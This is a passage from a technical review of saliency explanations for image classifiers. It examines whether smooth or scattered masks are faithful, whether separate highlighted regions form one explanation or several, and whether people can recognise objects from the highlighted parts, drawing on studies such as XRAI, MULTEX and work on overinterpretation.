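| ImageNet, enlarged from a coarse mask | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the penalty greatly improves soundness, and the improvement is clear. But the penalty also reduces completeness by 0.21 on ImageNet and 0.25 on CIFAR-100, which is more than the slight reduction they describe.

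A stricter test on CIFAR-10 used the worst result over all the labels. Without the penalty, soundness was 0.10, the lowest possible value, so for nearly every image some mask pushed a wrong label's score close to 1. The strongest penalty raised soundness only to 0.19, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.5 for the worst label.

Scatter alone doesn't explain these low scores. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a fully scattered map of random numbers had a soundness of 0.69, higher than the 0.58 for masks optimised at full resolution. Masks optimised with the same penalty but enlarged from a coarse grid scored 0.84. A random map can't create much evidence for a chosen label because it wasn't optimised to do so.

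For the same reason, a good soundness score can be easy to get. The method of Phang and colleagues also scored 0.84, but it returns the same mask whatever the label, so it never looks for a mask that supports a wrong label. When Gupta and colleagues reused the correct label's mask for every label, their own method's soundness rose sharply.

### Why restricting the search helps

Gupta and colleagues explain the benefit of compact regions with a linear classifier, which adds up one term per input and assigns the class by the sign of the total. Suppose the ten terms, in order, are 3, −1, 2, −2, 4, 1, −2, 3, −1 and 2. They add up to 9, so the label is "positive". If an explanation may consist of any four inputs, it can consist of the four with negative terms, which add up to −6 and give the wrong label. If the four inputs have to be consecutive, only seven of the 210 possible sets are allowed,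 and all seven have a positive total.

A consecutive run is the one-dimensional version of a compact region, with a total variation of at most 2. Gupta and colleagues prove that after a random shuffle of the inputs, long enough runs almost certainly all support the correct label. The required length grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs and with 1/γ², where γ is the margin by which the classifier gets its answers right. The proof treats each run as a random sample of the terms. Because the terms have a positive average, a large sample is very unlikely to have a negative total, and there are few enough runs that probably none of them does. (The theorem also assumes that no single term is too large.)

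But the argument also works for inputs that aren't next to each other. After the shuffle, a fixed list of scattered sets of the same size would be just as safe, provided it was no longer than the list of compact regions. The theorem therefore supports limiting the number of masks a method can choose from. Total variation is one way to do this, and it suits photographs because objects usually occupy connected areas.

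### Contiguous masks without a stronger penalty

Training can also make masks more contiguous. Phang and colleagues trained a second network, the masker, to produce a mask for any image. They compared a masker trained against one fixed ResNet-50 with one trained against a changing pool of classifiers. These classifiers kept learning from masked images, which made it harder for the masker to exploit any single classifier's weaknesses.

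The pool generally produced more contiguous masks. In the versions compared below, both maskers had to keep the label recognisable in the visible part and make the classifier uncertain about the hidden part. They also used the same total variation weight (0.001), so a stronger penalty doesn't explain the difference.

| Measure | Fixed classifier | Pool of classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, % (lower is better) | 35.7 | 33.4 |
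| Pixel precision against object outlines, % (higher is better) | 57.3 | 60.2 |
| Saliency metric (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Average mask value, % | 35.5 | 47.1 |

The pool's masks match the objects better, but they show more of the image and do worse on the saliency metric. Of these measures, only the saliency metric uses a classifier's output. It draws a box around the largest highlighted region, enlarges the box's contents and gives them to the classifier. The score is log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p), where a is the box's share of the image and p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class.

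The saliency metric favours compact shapes because it penalises large boxes, and a box around scattered pixels is large. A plain rectangle covering the middle half of every image scored −0.09, better than any masker in the comparison. So neither this metric nor the overlap with outlines is a good test of whether scattered pixels are faithful.

Phang and colleagues also removed equal shares of the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left. The pool's masks removed more useful information. This result supports the masks as guides to what classifiers in general can use, but it doesn't show what one classifier did use. Phang and colleagues warn that the pool may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier.

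### Adding up pixels into regions

Another approach computes pixel attributions first and then combines them into regions. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, divide the image into segments six times, at different levels of detail, and widen each segment by five pixels to include its edges. They compute integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline, so that neither dark nor bright pixels automatically get zero attribution. XRAI then builds a region by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area.

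They justify this with an axiom: if setting a feature to zero changes the output by Δy, that feature's attribution should be at least ε · Δy for some small positive ε. To test methods against it, they generated random functions of two pixels. Each function equals 1 when both pixels are 127 and lies between 0 and 0.5 at the other points of a grid, with a smooth surface in between. When both pixels are 127, changing either one makes the output fall sharply, so both should receive credit.

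Plain gradients fail because the slope at the peak is zero. Integrated gradients also sometimes gives one of the pixels zero, because each attribution depends on how the function behaves along the whole path from the baseline. The sum of the two attributions is always reliable, since sum completeness makes it equal to the rise from the baseline to 1.

This is a good reason to distrust a single bright pixel, but a weaker reason to trust a region, because the two pixels in the example make up the whole image. Sum completeness fixes the total of the attributions over the whole image but not over any part of it, so a segment's sum can still depend on the network's output for inputs very different from the photograph.

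On real networks, XRAI did much better than integrated gradients with the same baselines. The test started with a blurred photograph, sharpened the highest-ranked areas and recorded what share of the original probability returned. On ResNet50, the area under the resulting curve was 0.749 for XRAI, 0.760 for Grad-CAM and 0.575 for integrated gradients.

But the curve's horizontal axis is the picture's compressed file size as a share of the original's, not the number of sharpened pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose this because plotting against area "heavily penalizes" methods that produce connected regions. Scattered sharp pixels span more of the photograph than the same number in one place. They also avoided area partly because people find cluttered pictures harder to understand, which concerns plausibility. XRAI's lead therefore doesn't show that regions keep more of the score than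 the same number of scattered pixels.

### When the classifier really uses fine detail

Suppose a classifier responds to exactly the four scattered pixels in the grid above. The compact block contains only one of them. The smallest square containing all four has nine pixels, five of which are irrelevant. A smooth mask must therefore either miss some of the evidence or include irrelevant pixels.

Kolek and colleagues make this argument about real photographs. In one, a smooth mask can locate a harp but can't separate its strings from the child behind them. Their method, ShearletX, describes the image as a sum of small elongated patterns with different positions, sizes and directions, then keeps as few patterns as it can without losing the label. The resulting image showed the harp without the child. ShearletX also kept more of the class probability per unit of image information than smooth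 masks did, and created far fewer artificial edges than unrestricted pixel masks.

They also prove that, for an idealised continuous image, hiding some of these patterns can't create a new edge. But removing edges can still leave a misleading new shape. When a network mistook a photograph of hangers for a crab, ShearletX kept edges that together look like a crab. The network may well have responded to this shape, since it answered "crab". Finding out whether the method could also produce a convincing crab for a network that saw only hangers would require Gupta and colleagues' test with wrong labels.

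Grainy gradient maps raise a similar issue. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the grain reflects the network's sensitivity to very fine patterns rather than random noise. They trained networks that differed only in how smoothly the ReLU function bends at zero. On three datasets, with ten random starts each, sharper bends gave gradient maps with more fine detail on average. The grain depends on the network, so a method that smooths it away explains a smoother substitute for that network.

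They call the resulting difference the explanation gap and measure it by how much fine detail the smoothing removes, so any smoothing counts as a loss of faithfulness by definition. The measure doesn't test whether the smoothed map is worse at predicting which patches the score depends on, and a gradient's fine detail may matter little for that prediction.

Smoothing the network instead of the map avoids the gap. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained networks to resist adversarial changes and blurred the output of an early layer. The networks' gradient maps became more stable with no loss on a pixel-removal test of faithfulness, and 65 participants rated them as more trustworthy. But the maps explain a different, less accurate classifier. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to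 66.6% with the blur added.

### Comparisons at equal area

The best test would compare scattered and compact masks that show the same number of pixels. Two studies made this comparison with control masks that don't depend on the network, and they found opposite results. The table shows the probability of the correct class. The rows with grey filling come from Gupta and colleagues and average over all mask sizes. The rows with interpolation come from *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), which kept 10% of the pixels and estimated the rest from their neighbours.

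| Filling | Network and images | Random scattered pixels | Compact central region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | ResNet50, Imagenette | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Grey | ResNet50, off-centre crops of Imagenette | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Interpolation | ViT-S/16, ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Interpolation | ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The way removed pixels are filled in probably explains most of the reversal. Grey pixels scattered over the whole image disrupt it everywhere, while a compact region leaves part of the object intact. Trędowicz and colleagues point out that interpolation can rebuild much of a photograph from evenly spread samples, but it can't rebuild what lies far outside a central box. The studies also differ in their networks, images and mask sizes.

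The same bias affects the main result of Trędowicz and colleagues. Their method, SEAMS, has no total variation penalty. With 10% of the pixels kept and the rest interpolated, its masks retained an average probability of 0.74 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 0.51 for integrated gradients and 0.24 for the smooth masks of extremal perturbations. Because interpolation gives any spread-out mask an advantage, these results are weaker evidence against smoothness than they appear.

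SEAMS provides some evidence that a method can limit artificial patterns without penalising scatter. During the search, it randomly crops, rotates and recolours the masked picture and keeps changing the filling, so a pattern that works in only one exact arrangement is of little use. Masks made for ViT-S/16 gave a probability of 0.59 on that network and 0.54 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which was not used in the search. But random pixels gave 0.44 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so only the remaining 0.10 is clearly due to the choice of pixels.

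No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of scatter on faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues came closest in 2022 by changing only the penalty and comparing masks at equal pixel counts, but the penalty also changes which parts of the photograph a mask shows. A cleaner test would plant features in the images, as Li and colleagues did, using the same number of pixels in every image but scattering them in some and keeping them together in others. If smooth masks included the compact features but left out the scattered ones, the penalty would be excluding real evidence.

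## Do several separate highlighted regions form one explanation or many?

Separate highlighted regions form one explanation if the classifier needs all of them, and several if each is enough on its own. A heatmap doesn't show which. Suppose only two regions of a photograph affect the score, one on the left and one on the right. The table gives the scores of three possible classifiers.

| Visible regions | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds a share |
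|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of each region | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first classifier, whichever region appears first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing. In the second, whichever region appears first adds nothing and the other adds 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, each region gets 0.4 in both classifiers. Any other method that satisfies sum completeness and symmetry must also give each region 0.4, because the total is 0.8 and the regions are interchangeable.

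Kelly and Chockler's complete explanation doesn't distinguish between the first two classifiers either. When one region is enough, neither is necessary, and when both are needed, neither is sufficient alone. In both cases, the smallest region that is both sufficient and necessary consists of the two together.

The saliency map doesn't show how the regions combine. One way to measure this is to take the classifier's score with both regions, subtracting its scores with each region alone and adding its score with neither. The result is −0.8 for the first classifier, where either region is enough, and 0.8 for the second, where both are needed. It is 0 when each region adds a share of the score. The explanation could also list the alternatives, as "left or right" for the first classifier and "left and right" for the second.

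### Searching for alternatives on a grid

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for such alternatives in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and looked for minimal sufficient explanations, here the smallest sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the full image's probability. They used a VGG classifier and set hidden pixels to zero.

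Testing every combination of 49 patches is impractical, so the researchers used a beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of candidates at each step. It starts from the patches an ordinary heatmap ranks highest. In each round, it extends every candidate by one patch, trying the 15 highest-ranked patches the candidate doesn't yet contain. It then runs the classifier on all the results and keeps the best-scoring ones, up to 15 in the widest search. The rounds continue until the candidates reach the 90% threshold.

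About 80% of the photographs had an explanation of ten patches or fewer, or at most 20% of the image. Adding patches in the order given by Grad-CAM or the mask-optimising method I-GOS explained only about 50% of the photographs within the same limit. The search therefore found small sufficient regions that following a single heatmap's ranking would miss.

Shitole and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many explanations a photograph has. With the widest search, they report an average of 1.87 explanations that share no patches, and 4.51 if two explanations may share one patch. They also say the most common number without overlap is two. But another of their tables shows only one such explanation for 79% of the photographs, two for 15% and more for about 3%. If the percentages are correct, fewer than one photograph in five has more than one explanation without overlap.

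A structured attention graph displays the results, with up to three explanations at the top that overlap as little as possible. Below each one, the graph shows how the probability changes as patches are removed one at a time, and each branch ends when the probability falls below 40%. In one example, VGG mislabelled a seashore "shopping cart" because of a fence and its reflection in the water. The fence and reflection together gave a probability above 83%, the fence alone gave 52%, and the reflection alone wasn't enough, so the two regions supported the same label but weren't interchangeable.

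Shitole and colleagues tested whether these graphs help people predict the classifier's output. Sixty students in three groups each answered ten questions about which of two partly hidden photographs the classifier would give the higher probability for the original label. Those who saw a graph got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 for those who saw a single I-GOS heatmap and 5.3 for those who saw a Grad-CAM one. Guessing would give 5, so the single heatmaps hardly helped.

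The graph had an advantage because it contains measured probabilities for partly hidden versions of the same photograph. Participants could also click an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. In a follow-up with 40 more students, removing either the clicking feature or everything below the graph's top row lowered the scores. Even without clicking, the graph still beat both heatmaps, so its extra information helped, though people took longer to use it.

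### Searching with a spotlight

A set of patches can keep 90% of the original probability without keeping the label. If the full photograph gets 0.40 for "bird", a set that scores 0.36 passes even if another class scores higher. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, therefore require every explanation to reproduce the label. This requirement matters less at the 90% threshold than their criticism suggests. When they checked the grid method's explanations on ImageNet with ResNet50, the original label ranked first in 94% of them at that threshold, but in only 2% at a 1% threshold.

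Their tool, MULTEX, starts from the map of pixel responsibility that ReX produces and then searches it with a spotlight:

1. It places a circle at a random position and shows the classifier only the pixels inside.
2. If the label doesn't appear, it enlarges the circle a few times. If that fails, it returns the circle to its original size and moves it towards an area of higher responsibility.
3. Once the label appears, it hides everything again and reveals the pixels inside the circle, from the highest responsibility down, until the label returns.
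4. After several searches, it keeps the largest group of explanations in which no two overlap by more than a chosen amount.

The permitted overlap is a Dice coefficient between 0 (no shared pixels) and 1 (no restriction), whereas the grid method permits a chosen number of shared squares. The overlap limit can greatly change the number of explanations. Suppose a classifier labels an image "green" if at least half of its patches are green, and all four patches are. Any two patches are then enough, so there are six explanations, but at most two if they can't overlap. With 49 green patches and a threshold of 24, there are about 6 × 10¹³ explanations, but still at most two without overlap.

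The next table gives the share of about 3,900 ImageNet photographs for which each method found more than one explanation, with no overlap allowed.

| Network | Grid search, 90% of score | MULTEX, 90% of score and same label | MULTEX, same label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 28% | 13% | 98% |
| ViT-B/32 | 10% | 5% | 31% |

Chockler and colleagues conclude that MULTEX finds more explanations than the grid method, but at the 90% threshold this holds for only ResNet50 of the three networks. The number of explanations found depends much more on the score a region must reach than on the choice of tool. For ConvNeXt-Large, nearly every photograph has several separate regions that each produce the label, but few photographs have several regions that each produce it with close to the original probability.

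Alternative explanations can also expose possible mistakes. In a photograph of a tennis player, ResNet50 labels two regions that include part of the racket as "racket", each with a probability of about 0.23. It also gives that label to part of the player's shorts, with a probability of 0.25. A tool that returned only one explanation might have shown the racket but not the shorts.

### One explanation in several pieces

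A person or a lamp post in front of an object can divide the visible evidence into separate areas, so a faithful explanation may need pieces from both sides. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) presents CET, a tool built for such photographs. CET uses an earlier version of the responsibility search in ReX and does not require the final region to be connected.

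To test it, they covered parts of objects in ImageNet photographs and checked whether the explanations included any of the covering pixels. More than 60% of CET's explanations included none, almost 20 percentage points more than for RISE, the next best method. CET's explanations were also the smallest, which makes overlap less likely. But size doesn't fully explain the result, because a third tool, DeepCover, produced smaller explanations than RISE but overlapped the covering pixels more often.

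This test measures whether an explanation includes something people consider irrelevant. A covering object can still affect the classifier, for example by resembling part of another class. But if the visible parts of the original object are enough for the label, a minimal explanation doesn't need to include the covering pixels.

MULTEX has more difficulty with divided objects because its circle has to reach across the gap. In a preliminary experiment on one partly hidden bus, it still found an explanation made of separate pieces. The grid method did not, and its explanation included the shoulder of the man standing in front of the bus. MULTEX also found a smaller explanation, a thin strip on the left side of the bus. Since that strip was enough for the label, the explanation in separate pieces doesn't show that the classifier needed evidence from both sides of the man.

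### Gradual decline or alternatives

The third classifier in the opening example doesn't fit the choice between "and" and "or", because each region adds part of the score. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, measured how often real networks behave this way. They ran the grid search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this time filling the hidden patches with blurred pixels. They then removed patches from each explanation one at a time and counted the smaller sets, called sub-explanations, that still kept a given share of the full image's probability.

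In the opening example, the first classifier has two minimal sufficient explanations and no sub-explanations. The second has one explanation, and removing either region leaves 11% of the score. The third also has one explanation, but either region alone keeps 56% of the score, so it has two sub-explanations at a threshold of 50%.

The table shows averages per photograph for some of the networks. Swin-T and DeiT-S are vision transformers. The distilled version of DeiT-S learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

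| Network | Explanations | Patches per explanation | Sub-explanations with at least 50% of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if its score declines gradually as patches disappear, and disjunctive if it relies on alternative small sets of patches. ConvNeXt-T and the ordinary transformers are the most compositional. Newer convolutional networks and distilled transformers have more alternative sets, but their scores drop quickly when part of a set is missing. VGG19 and ResNet50 don't fit the disjunctive description well, because they have fewer explanations and sub-explanations than Swin-T.

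Larger explanations have more subsets to count. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of six has 62. This may account for part of Swin-T's lead, but it doesn't explain the difference Jiang and colleagues found when they changed how ConvNeXt-T rescales its internal activations. Both versions averaged 9.3 explanations of about 6.5 patches each. The number of sub-explanations fell from 3,090 with layer normalisation, which rescales across channels, to 673 with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel separately. Switching from layer to batch normalisation also reduced the count by 78% in a variant of Swin-T.

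Gradual decline also helps explain the MULTEX results for ConvNeXt-Large. If several parts of an image each add to the score, one part alone can be enough for the model to predict the label, but with a probability well below the original.

The explanation counts are less informative about separate regions, because a network can have ten explanations that all use slightly different patches of the same bird's head. VGG's average of 6.9 is far above the 1.87 that Shitole and colleagues found without overlap, presumably because the higher figure includes explanations that share patches.

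Different networks may also rely on different regions of the same photograph. For one photograph of a seashell, Kelly and colleagues found that ResNet152's sufficient region shared no pixels with another network's. To test whether regions useful to one network are also useful to another, Jiang and colleagues revealed pixels in the order given by one network's heatmap and measured another network's score. Heatmaps made for older convolutional networks worked well on every group of networks, but those made for ConvNeXt worked much less well on the older networks.

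### Repeated objects and logical rules

In an image of a basket of strawberries, any one strawberry could be enough for the label. Trędowicz and colleagues found that in scenes like this, their 2026 method, SEAMS, keeps one or a few of the objects, while attribution methods mark all of them. They say this is because SEAMS searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the output, so a second strawberry adds size without much benefit. Attribution methods, they say, mark every strawberry because each one influences the prediction.

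Shapley values may mark every strawberry even if hiding one from the full photograph would not lower the score. If any one strawberry were enough for the full score, hiding one while the others stayed visible would change nothing. Shapley values would still mark them all, because each strawberry matters when the others are absent.

The comparison is also visual and covers 14 photographs. SEAMS fills the hidden areas mainly with a heavily blurred copy of the same photograph, which can leave patches of strawberry red. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that their masks are sufficient only together with this filling. A mask that keeps one strawberry may therefore be sufficient partly because of the blurred remains of the others.

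A list of rules can show the alternatives that a single mask leaves out. In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) apply the beam search to labelled objects instead of grid squares. (*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, a 2025 paper, uses superpixels.) For a living room, the result might be "sofa, or wall and table". Vasu and colleagues call the full set of these alternatives a complete explanation. This differs from sum completeness and from Kelly and Chockler's single region.

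For bedrooms, the bed alone was a minimal explanation in 26% of the images, while 25% had one that required both the bed and the wall. So even for one network and one class, the bed can be a sufficient explanation by itself in some photographs but only in combination with the wall in others.

Reading the list as a logical formula requires monotonicity, because the rule "bed" implies that a visible bed is enough whatever else is visible. Vasu and colleagues say that scores typically grow as more objects appear, but their results include exceptions. When they kept only the objects of one explanation in images from ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, a vision transformer's score averaged 1.029 times its score on the full image, so some of the hidden objects must have lowered the score.

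They also removed all the objects named in the explanations. If the explanations included every reason for the answer, little of the score should remain. On the same dataset, VGG-19 kept 11% of its score and the transformer kept 31%, which may not be enough to keep the label. The transformer's 31% may come from objects that the search missed or from evidence spread across many objects.

Displaying such a rule as a heatmap can hide its structure again. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) finds a minimal set of a network's internal concepts that is sufficient for the answer and shows that set as a heatmap. A concept such as a texture can appear in several places, so two bright areas may belong to the same concept.

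### What separate regions imply about faithfulness

An explanation with several separate regions can still be faithful. If the classifier needs both a bird's head and its tail, an explanation that shows only one connected area around the head is incomplete. If either part is enough on its own, showing only the head correctly identifies a sufficient region, but it misleads a reader who concludes that hiding the head would change the label.

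When an explanation is minimal, all its separate pieces are needed, at least against the baseline used to find it. Practical methods don't guarantee minimality. Suppose two regions of 100 pixels are each enough for the label, but only when all 100 pixels are visible. If a ranking alternates between them, a method that reveals pixels in that order must reveal 199 to get the label. The result looks like one explanation in two pieces, although either region would have been enough. MULTEX reduces this risk by searching inside one circle at a time.

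Running the classifier on every combination of regions can show whether they form one explanation or several. Two regions require four runs, and ten require 1,024, which is still practical. Showing the right region alone also hides the background, so the result may differ from hiding only the left region in the full photograph. Repeating the runs with the background visible tests whether the relationship between the regions holds in the original scene.

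In the tennis photograph, hiding only the shorts might leave the label unchanged because the racket is still visible. Even then, the classifier might label a photograph "racket" when the player wears similar shorts but isn't holding a racket. Testing for this would require hiding only the racket.

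## Can people recognise the object from the highlighted parts alone?

People can often recognise an object from a small highlighted part of a photograph, but not from every region that is enough for the classifier. In three studies that showed people the 5% of each image chosen by an explanation method, between 19% and about 90% of answers were correct. Differences between the tasks account for some of that range. The rest depends on how much detail the region contains, how scattered it is and which parts of the scene it shows.

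### Pixels that are enough for a network but not for a person

The lowest figure comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. By "overinterpretation" they mean that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They look for a sufficient input subset, a small set of pixels that keeps the label's probability above a threshold when every other pixel has the dataset's mean colour. The search works backwards:

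1. Starting from the whole image, hide each visible pixel in turn, record the probability and reveal the pixel again.
2. Permanently hide the pixel whose absence lowers the probability least.
3. Repeat until no pixels are visible.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the probability reaches the threshold.

The search keeps hiding pixels after the classifier stops predicting the label, so it can find small regions that it would miss if it stopped there. But it tries only one order of removal, so an even smaller subset may exist. Searching a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet photograph would take about 4 billion, so for those images Carter and colleagues use gradients to choose 100 pixels to hide at each step.

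With a threshold of 0.99, the average subset on CIFAR-10 contained only 22 to 26 pixels, depending on the network. For their main experiment, Carter and colleagues kept the last 5% of pixels in each image, or about 51. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 10.

| Network | Whole images | 5% chosen by the search | 5% chosen at random | New network trained on the chosen 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
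| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 |

On average, the networks were 0.012 to 0.035 more confident on the 51 pixels than on the whole image, so the score form of unmasking monotonicity must fail for at least some of these images.

Four volunteers then tried to classify 100 images that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They chose among the ten classes and saw 5% of each image first, then 30%, then 50%. Their average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%, respectively. Carter and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 94% for human accuracy on whole images.

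The share of visible pixels correlates strongly with the volunteers' accuracy (R² = 0.94), but this result is based on only four people and three percentages of visible pixels. The pixels are also more scattered when fewer are shown. If they were in random positions, about 81% of them would have no visible neighbour at 5%, compared with 6% at 50%. The volunteers never saw 51 pixels (5%) in a single block, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they needed more pixels or just less scattered ones.

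### Other networks can't read these pixels either

Like people, other networks usually fail to recognise the object in these images. When Carter and colleagues gave the 51 pixels chosen for one ResNet18 to other networks trained on whole images, accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 26% and 29%. One of those networks was another ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting point, so most of what makes the pixels sufficient for the first network does not carry over even to a nearly identical one.

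Carter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the pixels hold real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on them reach nearly full accuracy. But in their experiments, a ResNet20 reached 94.9% when trained on the pixels chosen by a ResNet18 and 92.5% when trained on whole images. A twentieth of an image can't contain more evidence about the object than the whole image does. The choice of pixels probably reveals the ResNet18's prediction, and the ResNet20 learns to use it, much as Li and colleagues' retrained network identified the class from the position of a mask.

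On ImageNet, the regions are easier to interpret, though they often lie outside the object. Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed 9% of the image on average to reach 90% confidence. For a giant panda, the region included bamboo. For a pizza, it followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky. Someone who saw only the bamboo might guess "panda", but they would be inferring the animal from its surroundings.

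### The same percentage of a larger photograph

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) also showed people 5% of each image, but got very different results. They used 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and compared four sets of regions. Two sets came from Grad-CAM and XRAI explanations of a ResNet-152. The other two were the areas that 25 people in an earlier study had looked at most while classifying the photographs, and the areas those people had most often outlined as relevant.

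Participants read a label for one second, then saw a region on a black background and decided whether it matched. In the first experiment, with 24 people, the wrong labels could come from any other class. This made some trials easy, since a dark square is clearly not part of a desert. A second experiment with 24 new people therefore used only similar wrong labels, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse.

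The next table gives the error rates from the second experiment, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The last column shows how often the ResNet-152 placed the correct class among its top five when given the same regions of lighthouses and windmills. All values are percentages.

| Source of the region | People's errors, objects | People's errors, rooms | People's errors, landscapes | Network's top-five accuracy, objects |
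|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 35 |
| Outlines drawn by people | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 80 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 30 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 50 |

For the offices and dining rooms, the network never had the correct class in its top five, whichever regions it was given. People only had to accept or reject one label, while the network chose among 365 classes, so this result doesn't show that people are better at the task. One can still compare which regions helped each of them more.

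In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by showing each picture for only a tenth of a second. Participants then chose which of two objects they had seen. The researchers made the masks using ConvNeXt, the network whose accuracy on individual photographs best matched people's, and a method that averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. With 5% of the pixels visible, the 56 participants were right 84% of the time.

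Guessing explains only part of the gap between this result and the 19.2% on CIFAR-10. If people guessed at random whenever they did not recognise the object, they recognised about 68% of the masked photographs in MAPS but only about 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. Resolution probably explains more of the gap. A region in the experiments of Müller and colleagues contained about 52,000 screen pixels, a thousand times as many as the 51 in a region of a CIFAR-10 image. The percentage of an image that is visible is therefore a poor guide to how much a person can see.

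### Recognising an object and finding the same images hard

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the masks preserve what makes some photographs harder than others. For each of 40 photographs, they measured how often people were right with and without the mask, then correlated the two sets of results. A high correlation means that the photographs people found hard when whole were also the hard ones when masked.

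When the mask removed the background and left the whole object, people were right 93% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.38. Cluttered backgrounds may be part of what makes some photographs hard, which would explain the low correlation. With the network's masks, the correlation was at least 0.40 at every size tested, even the smaller sizes, where people saw much less of the object.

A third kind of mask came from Bubbles, a technique from psychology that reveals random round spots of an image and records which ones help people answer correctly. Making these masks took about 36,000 trials for the 40 photographs. People recognised more objects with the network's masks than with the masks made from other people's answers (p = 0.016). The advantage in the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A network's heatmap can thus be a good guide to what people need to see,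 at least if the network was chosen because its results resemble people's.

### Which parts the region shows

Grad-CAM and XRAI both produce connected regions, and Müller and colleagues limited both to 5% of the image, so the differences between them probably come mostly from which parts they show. In offices and dining rooms, XRAI often highlighted a chair seat, a table leg or a dark computer screen, which people found hard to identify. Grad-CAM tended to include the dishes on a dining table. With lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of the building and missed the more distinctive top.

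Neither method is better for every kind of photograph, and the ranking can also change with the size of the highlighted regions. When Müller and colleagues enlarged the regions, XRAI became the method that best helped the network recognise rooms, with a top-five accuracy of about 90% once more than 30% of the image was visible. They didn't test people with the larger regions.

The ratings showed the same pattern as the errors. When 32 participants rated how well each region depicted its class on a scale from 1 to 10, they gave XRAI 8.6 for objects and 4.5 for rooms, and Grad-CAM 6.7 for objects and 7.2 for rooms. People's opinions in this study were therefore a fair guide to what they could recognise, but neither the ratings nor the errors show what the network had used.

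Even a single compact piece can become unrecognisable after a small cut. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. They recruited thousands of online participants, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*. The smallest crops that people can still reliably recognise are called minimal recognisable configurations. Reducing them slightly further lowered the recognition rate by 71 percentage points on average.

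Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, compared these crops with the slightly smaller versions and found that the smaller ones had sometimes lost a short piece of outline, and sometimes the point where two outlines meet. They also changed the crops directly, for example by recolouring four pixels or fewer so that a horse's eye no longer stood out as a dark point. Many of these changes significantly reduced recognition.

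A minimal recognisable configuration is roughly a person's equivalent of a minimal sufficient explanation. Networks also have such crops, but different ones. On the crops chosen by people, the networks' recognition fell by only 14 points. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the search with a network choosing the crops, and the probability of the correct class fell by 0.99 at the last step.

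Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found many pairs of crops that differed by a single row or column of pixels, yet a network classified only one of each pair correctly. Many of these crops were larger than the average minimal crop for people. A method that trims a region to the minimum a classifier needs may therefore remove a detail that a person needs, or keep an edge that only the network uses.

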